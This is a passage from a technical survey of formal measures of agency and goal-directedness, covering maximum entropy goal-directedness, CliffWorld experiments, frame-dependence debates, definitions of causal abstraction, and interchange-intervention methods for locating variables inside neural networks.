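The best model of our mouse is the 80% policy. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the best model would predict it perfectly and MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because reliably avoiding an outcome also counts as evidence of a goal under MEG.

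MEG depends on how the mouse behaves, not on how its policy would change, so a mouse with a fixed rule can score as highly as one that learns. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage. They point out that the same mouse-and-cheese model can include or omit mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only when the model includes them.

However, the score depends on the conditions in which the analyst observes the system. For example, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese if the cheese is always on the right, 0.37 if the cheese is there 90% of the time, and 0 if it is there half the time. Interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might distinguish a true goal from one that happens to fit a single set of conditions, but MacDermott and colleagues leave that to future work.

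### Changing only the target

An analyst who doesn't know a system's utility function can choose a target and take the best score over all utility functions of that target. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

Now suppose the mouse always goes right and the cheese is on either side equally often. With "gets the cheese" as the target, every model policy goes to the cheese with some probability a, whichever side the cheese is on. The model therefore assigns the mouse's move a probability of a when the cheese is on the right and 1 − a when it is on the left. The average log probability is ½ ln a + ½ ln(1 − a), which is highest at a = ½. Its value there is ln ½, the same as for random guessing, so MEG is 0.

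When the target is the mouse's own move, every model policy goes right with some probability b, wherever the cheese is. Setting b = 1 predicts the mouse perfectly, so MEG is 0 − ln ½ ≈ 0.69. The same calculation gives scores for other mice and for a target that combines the move with the cheese's position.

| Mouse | Target: gets the cheese | Target: its own move | Target: its own move and the cheese's position |
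|---|---|---|---|
| always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| always goes right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows only how predictable each mouse is from what it sees. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for its own actions if the analyst allows a rich enough set of utility functions. For this reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful.

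Their solution is to leave the system's actions out of the target, but this doesn't settle which variables to include. If we replace the mouse's move with its position, which is an ordinary outcome to care about, the mouse that always goes right still scores 0.69, while the mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0. An analyst who measured only position would conclude that the first mouse had a goal and the second had none. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating MEG as evidence from a particular set of variables. A low score may only mean that the set leaves out the real target.

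They also warn that scores can depend on how finely the analyst divides a variable. For example, if the analyst counts staying put as a third option, the cheese-seeking mouse's score rises from ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, even though the mouse never stays put.

Leaving out an input can also change the result. If the model omits the cheese's position, the cheese-seeking mouse seems to move at random and neither move seems better than the other, so its score falls from 0.69 to 0. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the same omission could make a mouse with a fixed rule look like an agent.

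In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and see no general way to tell such goals apart. In a maze where all the cheese is cheddar, "gets cheese" and "gets cheddar" always have the same value, so MEG gives them the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The example doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because an experimenter could add brie to the maze and see which cheese the mouse goes for. However, the experimenter would first have to think of distinguishing cheddar from other cheeses.

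Another of their objections, that MEG is too permissive, is weaker. They argue that wandering at random in a maze with no cheese is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, but they acknowledge in a footnote that MEG is always 0 for a target that the system cannot affect.

### Choosing a target partway to the goal

An analyst who can't measure the final target may be able to detect a goal by measuring something that happens earlier. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of intermediate variables blocks every path between a system's decisions and a target, the system's goal-directedness score is at least as high for those variables as for the target. If every path is blocked, then once we know the intermediate variables, knowing the decisions gives us no more information about the target.

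To prove this, MacDermott and colleagues give each setting of the intermediate variables the average utility that follows from it. Because the paths are blocked, this average doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy has the same expected utility whether we calculate it from the target or from the intermediate variables. Any model policy available for the target is therefore also available for the intermediate variables, which they call pseudo-terminal goals. They infer that a system with goals for next week must also appear to have goals for tomorrow, so analysts don't need to look arbitrarily far ahead.

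The condition is hard to meet because it covers paths through common causes as well as through effects. The mouse's position is on the causal path from its move to getting the cheese, but it doesn't block every path, because the cheese's position affects both where the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. This is why the mouse can score 0.69 for getting cheese and 0 for its own position. The two positions together block every path, and the mouse scores 0.69 for the pair. A description of tomorrow would likewise have to include anything that influences both today's decisions and next week's outcome.

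The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a high score for an intermediate target means a high score for the outcome it leads to. The mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for the two positions together but 0 for getting cheese. A well-chosen intermediate target therefore keeps an analyst from missing a goal, but the analyst can still misidentify it. Similarly, leaving out whether the thermometer is correct made its designer seem to want the thermometer for its own sake.

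### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. Wind pushes it an extra square upward 30% of the time. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. The researchers scored each policy twice, once using a known reward function and once using a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function over the agent's positions.

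One experiment used a policy that made the best moves, with some of them replaced by random moves. With 10% of moves replaced, the policy scored 2.4 for the known reward it was built to earn and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function found by search. With 50% replaced, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% replaced both were below 0.1. Both scores fell as behaviour became more random, as they should. But at 10%, the score for the best-fitting utility function was about eleven times the score for the known reward.

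In the other experiment, they made the goal region larger and scored the best policy for each size.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the known reward | Score for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is large, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. The slight rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this pattern. The other score stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it well. The highest-scoring goal was therefore narrower than the one the policy was designed for. With one goal square, the search scored lower than the known reward, whereas a perfect search would have scored at least as high. The method guarantees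 only a lower bound because the utility function learned by the neural network may not be the best one.

### What other measures ask the analyst to supply

Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares two descriptions of a system. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent has a goal and usually picks the best action for reaching it. The method starts from even odds and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. Its general version gives shorter descriptions more weight. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When it goes straight to the magenta balloon, the method gives odds of about 940 to 1 that it is an agent. When it runs in circles, the method classes it as almost certainly a device. Another triangle sets off towards one balloon and then turns towards a different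 one. It counts as an agent only if the analyst allows agents to change goals, and otherwise as a device. The analyst also has to supply the system's boundary, a class of possible devices, a list of possible goals, a model of the environment and prior probabilities. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result subjective.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. The analyst supplies a machine, with its inputs, outputs and internal states, and an imagined decision problem with hidden states and rewards (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). An interpretation map assigns each internal state a belief about the hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if these beliefs follow Bayes' rule as inputs arrive and every output is the best action given the current belief. In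 their example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine takes action 1 when this number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

The test is easy to pass because the hidden states and rewards don't have to exist physically. For any deterministic machine, we can imagine a hidden state that always copies the machine's internal state, and a reward for whatever output the machine gives in that state. The beliefs then update correctly and every output is optimal. Even a rock passes if we interpret its goal as doing whatever it does. The interpretation is informative only if the analyst has an independent reason to choose a particular decision problem. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), from the same line of research, interprets only outward behaviour, so the analyst no longer has to specify the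 internal states.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) propose a more practical measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They give language models tasks in a simulated world of blocks, such as building a tower of a given height, which requires the ability to measure blocks. They then compare each model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means that the model fully uses its capabilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The measure distinguishes a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't fully use the capabilities it has, but the researchers have to choose the task and identify the relevant capabilities beforehand. If they get the capabilities wrong, the score can exceed 1.

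### Is agency always relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition of agency can avoid choices like these. They start from four properties that a system needs in order to be an agent, and argue that each depends on a prior commitment:

- An agent is separate from its surroundings, so someone has to draw a boundary. For a learning system built on a neural network, the boundary could include the whole network or only the last few layers.
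- An agent is the source of its own actions. Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that the answer depends on the causal variables.
- An agent has goals, so we need a standard for which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to want exactly that.
- An agent adapts to its inputs, so someone has to decide which changes count as adapting. If a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, one analyst may say that the system adapts and another that it never changes.

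Abel and colleagues call this set of four commitments a reference frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

The missing proof matters because the conclusion doesn't follow from the four points alone. If a system lacked one of the properties in every frame, it would not be an agent in any of them. To show that agency depends on the frame, we need a system that has all four properties in one frame and lacks at least one in another. The slot-machine gambler is a good candidate, since the gambler's policy adapts only if the model leaves out the previous round. The argument about boundaries is less convincing because, as Abel and colleagues concede, it is natural to say that a different boundary identifies a different agent. The two analysts would then be talking about different agents.

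Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency depends on it. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but speed isn't a matter of opinion, and physicists can convert it exactly between frames. Some frames for agency are also worse than others, such as the model of the mouse that leaves out a common cause of its move and its reward. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

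Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. They propose an objective requirement that an agent's past activity must change its rules for transforming inputs, so memory combined with a fixed rule is not enough.

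However, whether a system meets this requirement also depends on how we describe it. If we treat a neural network's weights as part of its rule, the rule changes as the network learns. If we treat them as part of its state, a fixed rule updates that state at every step, and the network fails the requirement. Both descriptions give the same predictions, so the choice between them is an example of Abel and colleagues' point about adaptation.

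The work of Jørgensen and colleagues suggests a more promising reply, which is to accept that agency depends on the frame and ask when two frames agree. They define an agent relative to a causal model, a utility function and a standard of rationality. But once someone has specified how the variables and interventions in two models correspond, whether one is a causal abstraction of the other is a factual question. Jørgensen and colleagues put few formal limits on how interventions may correspond, and think any further limits should come from the context. The analyst therefore still has to make a choice, but others can check whether the resulting model gets the effects of interventions right.

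## When does a high-level variable have a well-defined causal effect?

A total cholesterol level of 200 could consist of 150 units of low-density cholesterol (LDL) and 50 of high-density cholesterol (HDL), or of 100 units of each. LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so the two combinations carry different risks. Setting someone's total to 200 therefore has no single effect on their risk.

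Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a hypothetical version with numbers:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

In Spirtes and Scheines's example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% independently have high LDL, which makes the overall risk of heart disease about 48%. Setting total cholesterol to medium could cut the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%. They call such a manipulation ambiguous because the total doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes.

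Ordinary research can easily miss this problem. About 61% of untreated people with a medium total have heart disease, but that is not the risk under either way of producing that total. A randomised trial of a drug that raises HDL would find a risk of 10%, and doctors could not tell from its results that another drug with the same effect on the total would give a risk of 80%.

Whether a manipulation is ambiguous also depends on which effect we ask about. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total and is 10%, 30% or 80%, so the total now has a definite effect on heart disease. The risk of another disease depends on HDL alone and can be either 20% or 90% at a medium total, so the total still has no definite effect on that disease.

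The same thing can happen in a neural network. Suppose the output is a − b, where a and b are the activations of two neurons. If we set their sum to 10, the output is 4 when a is 7 and b is 3, but 0 when both are 5, so the sum has no well-defined effect. The difference does have one, because every way of setting it to 4 gives an output of 4. Suppose also that b happens to be 3 on every input a researcher tries. The output then always equals the sum minus 6. A variable can therefore perfectly predict a network's output on the inputs tested without having a well-defined effect on it.

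One remedy is to describe the intervention in more detail. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) puts total cholesterol and its components in the same model. Raising the total while every component keeps its usual equation would be contradictory, so the experimenter has to disconnect at least one component from its equation and specify which. If that component is LDL, raising the total by 30 raises LDL by 30. This makes the intervention definite, but only by turning it into an intervention on LDL. Dong argues in *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* that an intervention is well-defined if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it, so the answer depends on the question under study.

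### Exact transformations

To say in general when a high-level variable is legitimate, we need a way to compare two causal models of the same system. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, connect the models with two maps. The map on states, τ (tau), turns each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level one, for example by adding two variables. The map on interventions, ω (omega), turns each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed intervention i,

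τ(low-level distribution after i) = high-level distribution after ω(i)

We can carry out a low-level intervention in the detailed model and then summarise the outcome at the high level, or we can translate the intervention into the simpler model and carry it out there. Both methods must give the same probabilities for the high-level results.

For example, suppose neurons W₁ and W₂ feed into Z₁ = 2W₁ + W₂ and Z₂ = W₁ + 2W₂, and τ takes the average of each pair. Setting the W neurons to (1, 3) makes the Z neurons (5, 7), and setting them to (4, 0) makes the Z neurons (8, 4). The W average is 2 both times and the Z average is 6 both times. The high-level equation, that the Z average is three times the W average, holds because each W neuron's weights into the Z neurons sum to 3. If we change the second equation to Z₂ = W₁ + W₂, the same two settings give Z averages of 4.5 and 6, so the transformation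 fails because the W average no longer determines the Z average.

Exactness also depends on which interventions we allow. In this example, an experimenter may set both W neurons, both Z neurons or all four. If the experimenter set only W₁, the W average could still vary with W₂, so this intervention would not match any intervention that fixes the average.

The map ω must also give every high-level intervention at least one low-level counterpart, so that someone could carry it out. And it must preserve order, meaning that if one intervention only adds to another at the low level, it must do the same at the high level. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies, and the high-level variable is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and also setting X₁ to 0 makes it 0. At the low level, the second intervention only adds to the first. But at the high level, setting the sum to 0 conflicts with setting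 it to 1, even though each intervention separately gives the right distribution.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that several familiar simplifications are exact transformations. A modeller can drop variables that affect nothing else and, in models without loops, variables on which nobody intervenes. But dropping a common cause may leave the noise in the remaining variables correlated, as in the case of the mouse that sees the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' definition of a causal game excludes correlated noise, so an exact transformation can produce a model to which the definition of agency no longer applies. Rubenstein and colleagues also give no criterion for choosing among a model's many exact transformations, one of which is the model itself.

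### Stricter definitions of abstraction

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that exact transformation is too permissive. Suppose the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and each of two models is certain to be in one particular state. Each is then an exact transformation of the other, even if one describes cholesterol and the other a gas grill. Requiring the two models to match for every distribution of the low-level noise excludes this case.

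Another problem remains because the modeller can choose ω freely. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model and is unrelated to it in the second. In the first model, the modeller allows only interventions that set X₁, and in the second, only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If ω pairs these interventions, the models match in both directions, even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first.

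Beckers and Halpern therefore derive the map on interventions from τ. For each low-level intervention, we let the untouched variables take every combination of values and list the high-level states that result. If these are exactly the states in which certain high-level variables have certain values, the intervention counts as setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no high-level counterpart. For example, suppose two neurons are each on (1) or off (0), and the high-level variable is the number that are on. Setting the neurons to (1, 0) counts as setting the total to 1, because no other total is possible. Setting only the first neuron to 1 has no counterpart, because the total could be 1 or 2, depending on the second neuron.

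The high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level one if τ reaches every high-level state, the allowed interventions correspond under this rule, and the two routes agree in each individual case:

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i))

Here M_L and M_H give the states of the low-level and high-level models, u is a setting of the low-level noise, τ_U maps u to high-level noise, and ω_τ is the derived map on interventions.

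In one example, three independent bits determine two high-level variables. The first is 1 if x₁ or x₃ is 1, and the second is 1 if x₂ or x₃ is 1. When the bits are (0, 0, 1), the high-level state is (1, 1), and setting x₃ to 0 changes it to (0, 0). But all four high-level states are still possible once x₃ is 0, so under the rule, this intervention counts as no intervention at the high level. The high-level model would then have to give both (1, 1) and (0, 0) for the same situation, so it is not a τ-abstraction. If the experimenter always holds x₃ at 0, the conflict disappears and the model is a τ-abstraction.

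A strong τ-abstraction doesn't allow such restrictions. The two routes must agree for every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart. The three-bit example fails the first requirement. Beckers and Halpern give an example that fails only the second. In a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, the high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black too. Nobody can set one count and leave the other unrestricted, so the model is a τ-abstraction only for interventions that set both counts.

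A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable summarises a separate cluster of low-level variables. In the example of the two on/off neurons, suppose the output is 1 only when both are on. Setting the total to 1 then gives an output of 0 whichever neuron is on, so the total has a well-defined effect on the output. If the output is instead 1 only when the first neuron is on and the second is off, the two ways of reaching a total of 1 give different outputs. The total's effect is then not well defined, for the same reason as total cholesterol's.

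| Definition | Map on states | Map on interventions | The two routes must agree for |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact transformation | any function τ | chosen separately, preserving order | allowed interventions, given one noise distribution |
| τ-abstraction | τ must reach every high-level state | derived from τ | allowed interventions, for every noise setting |
| strong τ-abstraction | as above | derived from τ and covering every high-level intervention | all interventions with a counterpart, for every noise setting |
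| constructive abstraction | a separate function for each cluster | as above | as above |

Neural activations are usually treated as real numbers, which can cause a problem when they are averaged. Beckers and Halpern class the averaging of real-valued variables as constructive, but their own rule seems to exclude it. If two neurons can take any real value, fixing one still leaves every average possible, so the rule treats this as no intervention on the average. Yet changing the first neuron from 2 to 6 while the second stays at 4 raises the average from 3 to 5. Beckers and Halpern find the same problem when the low-level variables are an object's mass, speed and height and the high-level ones are its kinetic and potential energy. The average is still a τ-abstraction if the experimenter always sets both neurons. The problem also goes away if activations are bounded, because fixing one neuron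 then rules out some averages.

Xia and Bareinboim (2023), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, also require that no influence leaves a cluster and later returns to it. Grouping a neuron in layer 1 with one in layer 3, for example, could create a loop through a variable in layer 2. They point out that the earlier definitions only check whether one given model is an abstraction of another. Their method constructs a high-level model from clusters of variables and clusters of values. Carbohydrates, fat and protein can form one cluster, for example, and all meals with the same value of 4C + 9F + 4P (in grams) can share one value, the number of calories. This grouping is valid only if the outcome depends on calories and not on where they come from.

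Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions that they did not specify. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. These examples may not refute the conjecture, since the unspecified conditions might exclude them, but they show that a strong abstraction need not give each high-level variable its own cluster of low-level variables. This matters for neural networks, which may use the same neurons for several variables. If a and b are the activations of two neurons, and one variable is a + b and another is a − b, both variables depend on both neurons, so no division of the neurons into clusters separates them. Researchers usually re-describe the activations with an alignment map before dividing them into clusters.

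*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives a formal account of such distributed variables, using interventions that do more than set variables to constants. It also proposes a stricter kind of constructive abstraction, which requires each high-level mechanism to match some combination of low-level mechanisms, while the usual kind compares the overall results of interventions. This stricter kind seems well suited to agency, which depends on mechanisms, but the paper leaves open how often ordinary examples meet the condition. It also reports that researchers disagree about which definition of abstraction suits which situation.

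### When the match is only approximate

Few useful high-level models are exact. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) discuss a model of El Niño that summarises detailed maps of wind and sea temperature in a few variables and predicts the effects of changes only roughly. They compare the high-level model's prediction with the low-level model's result, translated into high-level variables, and measure the distance between them for the combination of intervention and noise where they differ most. If this distance is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α. An error of 0 means it is an exact τ-abstraction.

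In the first cholesterol example, a model based on total cholesterol has to give one risk for a medium level, though the true risk is either 10% or 80%. The best compromise is 45%, which is wrong by 35 percentage points in both cases. If we treat the risk itself as the outcome, α is 0.35.

We can get a smaller error by averaging over the ways people actually carry out the intervention. Beckers and colleagues give the example of heating a room to 70°F, which nobody does by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Suppose nine in ten treatments that produce medium total cholesterol do so through high LDL. A model that predicts a risk of 80% is then right nine times out of ten and wrong by 70 points otherwise, for an average error of 7 points. But if doctors switch to drugs that raise HDL, its error becomes 70 points every time. So unlike an exact abstraction, a small average error doesn't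 guarantee that the effect is the same however the intervention is carried out.

Small errors at the low level can also become large ones at the high level. If a high-level variable records whether an activation is above 0.5, an error of 0.02 can change 0.49 to 0.51 and the variable from "no" to "yes". Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose how to measure error, and that measure may give no weight to variables that don't matter for the researcher's question.

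Approximation is a particular problem for a definition of agency that depends on whether arrows exist. Suppose changing the reward raises the probability of an action from 0.50 to 0.60. A high-level model that always gives 0.55 is wrong by only 0.05 in each case, but it has no arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy, so an analyst who accepted that error would fail to identify the agent.

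### Which criteria depend on the inquirer's purpose?

A high-level variable can pass all these tests and still be useless, so philosophers have looked for further criteria. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, hold that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. The choice of variables is partly subjective. After a traffic accident, for example, an engineer may include the design of the road while a psychologist includes the driver's recent break-up, and both models can be accurate.

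Some of their criteria are formal, including two that Kenton and colleagues also recommend. Different variables should be logically independent, which rules out separate variables for whether Martha says "hello" and whether she says it loudly. The values of a single variable should be mutually exclusive, which rules out a variable that records only whose rock hits a bottle, since two rocks could both hit it. Anyone can check these conditions once the possible states are clear. Logical independence matters in the pixel example because the logical connection between the counts prevents a strong abstraction.

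Whether a variable has enough values depends on what else is in the model. A model of why a stuck door opens only needs to record whether someone pushed it hard. If the model also includes an alarm that any push sets off, the variable needs separate values for no push, a normal push and a hard push. Someone has to decide which effects are of interest, such as the alarm, but given that choice, whether the variable has enough values is also a factual matter.

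Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest checking whether a causal verdict stays the same as the modeller adds variables. If the verdict keeps changing, that is a reason to distrust it. The check is formal, but its result depends on which variables the modeller thinks to add.

Philosophers who define causes by the results of interventions often add that good variables can be measured and manipulated, have stable effects across circumstances, and have only a few strong causal connections. Measurability and stability depend on facts about the system and the available instruments. How much accuracy to give up for a simpler model depends on the model's purpose, but once that purpose is fixed, whether a set of variables serves it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

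Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, doubts that such criteria are strong enough. She argues that James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation puts no effective limits on variables, so it either fails to favour high-level explanations or favours them too strongly. The formal criteria do leave the choice of variables partly open, because they rule out bad variables without picking out one best set.

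### Do agency labels survive an exact abstraction?

The definition of agency relies on interventions on mechanisms, so those interventions also need low-level counterparts. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* concludes that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm should run on a model that is an exact transformation of the raw computation. For a learning system, the raw computation could include its whole training history. An instruction such as "change how the reward depends on position" would then have to specify which weights or parts of the environment to change, and how.

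Different ways of carrying out such an instruction can have different effects. For example, the mouse adapts to slippery ice only if the ice stays that way long enough. Until someone specifies the duration, "make the ice slippery" is as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to 200." One commenter on the forum post thought such problems probably made causal models a poor framework for agency. A reply pointed out that any claim about what would happen if X were true faces the same difficulty, because X could come about in many ways.

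Even if every intervention has a definite counterpart, the labels "decision" and "utility" can change between a detailed model and an exact abstraction of it. The argument for this is original to this report and uses a constructed example. A controller sets a greenhouse heater to "on" or "off" (D), which affects the temperature (X), which affects whether the plants grow (U). With normal wiring, "on" makes the greenhouse warm and "off" leaves it cool; reversed wiring swaps these effects, and if the heater is disconnected, the greenhouse is always cool. The plants may need warmth, need cool air, or grow equally well in either. The controller learns the best policy for growing the plants and chooses "off" if both settings are equally good.

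| Wiring | Plants need warmth | Plants need cool air | Plants grow in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | on | off | off |
| reversed | off | on | off |
| disconnected | off | off | off |

The wiring is the mechanism of X and the type of plant is the mechanism of U. The controller responds to the wiring when the plants need warm air or need cool air, but not when they grow in both, so it doesn't value temperature for its own sake. It responds to the type of plant when the wiring is normal, but not when the heater is disconnected. The algorithm labels D as a decision, U as a utility and X as a chance variable.

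Now suppose the plants always need warmth, and an analyst leaves growth out of the model. The smaller model correctly predicts the result of every intervention on the heater, the temperature, the wiring or the policy, so it is a τ-abstraction for these interventions. But the algorithm now labels temperature as a utility, just as it labelled the mouse's position as a utility when the analyst left out the cheese. The label depends on whether the model includes anything else that temperature affects.

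A defender of the definition could reply that the smaller model is exact only because nobody is allowed to change the plants. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, changing them would count as doing nothing in the smaller model, since every state of that model would still be possible. But the change would alter the policy, so the smaller model is not a strong abstraction. Requiring strong abstraction for mechanisms as well as object-level variables would therefore exclude the smaller model.

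But this requirement is not enough to preserve the labels. Suppose another analyst combines temperature and growth into one outcome with four values, such as "warm and growing", and combines the wiring and the type of plant into that outcome's mechanism, which has nine values. This is a constructive abstraction and loses no information. It should even meet Lorenz and Tull's stricter condition, because the equation for the combined outcome is the temperature equation followed by the growth equation.

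The policy responds to the new mechanism, the combined outcome has no effects to cut, and the response stops when the heater is disconnected. The algorithm therefore labels the whole outcome, including temperature, as a utility. In the detailed model, switching to plants that grow at either temperature cut the link between temperature and growth, which showed that temperature was only useful for growth. The experimenter can still make this switch, but it now changes the mechanism of a single variable, so the algorithm no longer uses it to test what the controller values. Similarly, the actor-critic system's coarse model was accurate but merged two agents into one.

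Preserving the labels therefore requires keeping both the predictions and the boundaries between variables where the tests cut. Another option is to treat utility as a function of the outcomes, as Jørgensen and colleagues do, instead of as a label on a variable. This works for the combined outcome, because the controller's choices across all nine settings show that it prefers the values in which the plants grow, whatever the temperature. It doesn't help the analyst who left growth out, because any utility function in that model can depend only on the heater and the temperature.

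## How do interchange interventions test for a variable inside a network?

The definitions of abstraction set conditions that a legitimate high-level variable must meet, but they don't provide a way to find one among a network's activations. Interpretability researchers often test candidates with interchange interventions, in which they run a network on one input but replace some of its activations with their values on another input. If those activations carry a certain variable, the output should change exactly as it would if only that variable had changed.

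### The procedure

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The researcher starts with a high-level model, for example that the network first computes P = x + y and then adds z. The researcher then guesses which activations carry P and chooses two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 6). The network runs on the base, but with those activations replaced by their values from its run on the source. In the high-level model, the same replacement sets P to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves z at 3, so the predicted output is 12. If the network outputs something else, either it doesn't compute P or the researcher chose the wrong activations.

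One successful swap could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one the high-level model predicts:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network's output on b, with activations from s = model's output on b, with P from s]

The sum runs over N pairs of a base b and a source s, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If IIA is 1 over all possible pairs, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network for these interventions. Geiger and colleagues' general theory uses lower values to measure approximate abstraction. Because IIA is an average, it can fall when the mix of cases changes, as could the score of the cholesterol model that was right nine times out of ten.

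### A variable spread over two units

Suppose the adding network has two hidden units, h1 = P + z and h2 = P − z, and its output is h1. We can swap either unit, both units, or only their average, (h1 + h2)/2.

| Run | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| base (1, 2, 3), no swap | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| source (4, 5, 6), no swap | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| base with h1 from the source | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| base with h2 from the source | 6 | 3 | 6 |
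| base with both from the source | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| base with (h1 + h2)/2 from the source | 12 | 6 | 12 |

Swapping whole units never gives 12. The unit h1 mixes P with z, so copying it also copies the source's z. But (h1 + h2)/2 equals P, and (h1 − h2)/2 equals z, so we can describe the hidden layer by these two quantities instead. We change the first from 3 to 9, leave the second at 3, and convert back to get h1 = 9 + 3 = 12 and h2 = 9 − 3 = 6.

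If x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, this swap gives the predicted output for every pair, so its IIA is 100%. Swapping h1 alone works only when the base and source have the same z, which is true of 10% of pairs. Swapping h2 alone changes nothing, but it still scores 6.7% because the two inputs have the same P in 6.7% of pairs.

The choice of pairs also determines which hypotheses the test can separate. In a rival model, the network first computes Q = y + z and then adds x. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), this model predicts 1 + 11 = 12, so the successful swap supports it just as well. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the model with P still predicts 12, which is what the network outputs, but the model with Q predicts 13. No swap in this layer could match the rival model's predictions on every pair, because the layer holds x and y only as a sum.

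The output never reads h2, so the network may not use P, and the swap may only be moving h1 to the right value. The next section covers this problem.

### Learning the alignment map

The two formulas that turned h1 and h2 into P and z together form an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a network's activations so that high-level variables can be matched to parts of the new description. In a layer with thousands of units, nobody can work out such a map by inspection. Early researchers searched through groups of neurons, assuming that each variable had neurons of its own.

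Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, removed that assumption with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a rotation, which describes the same activations along a new set of perpendicular axes. The network's weights stay frozen. Starting from a random rotation, the method performs swaps along some of the new axes and compares the outputs with the high-level model's predictions. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer together. Each swap computes

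h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

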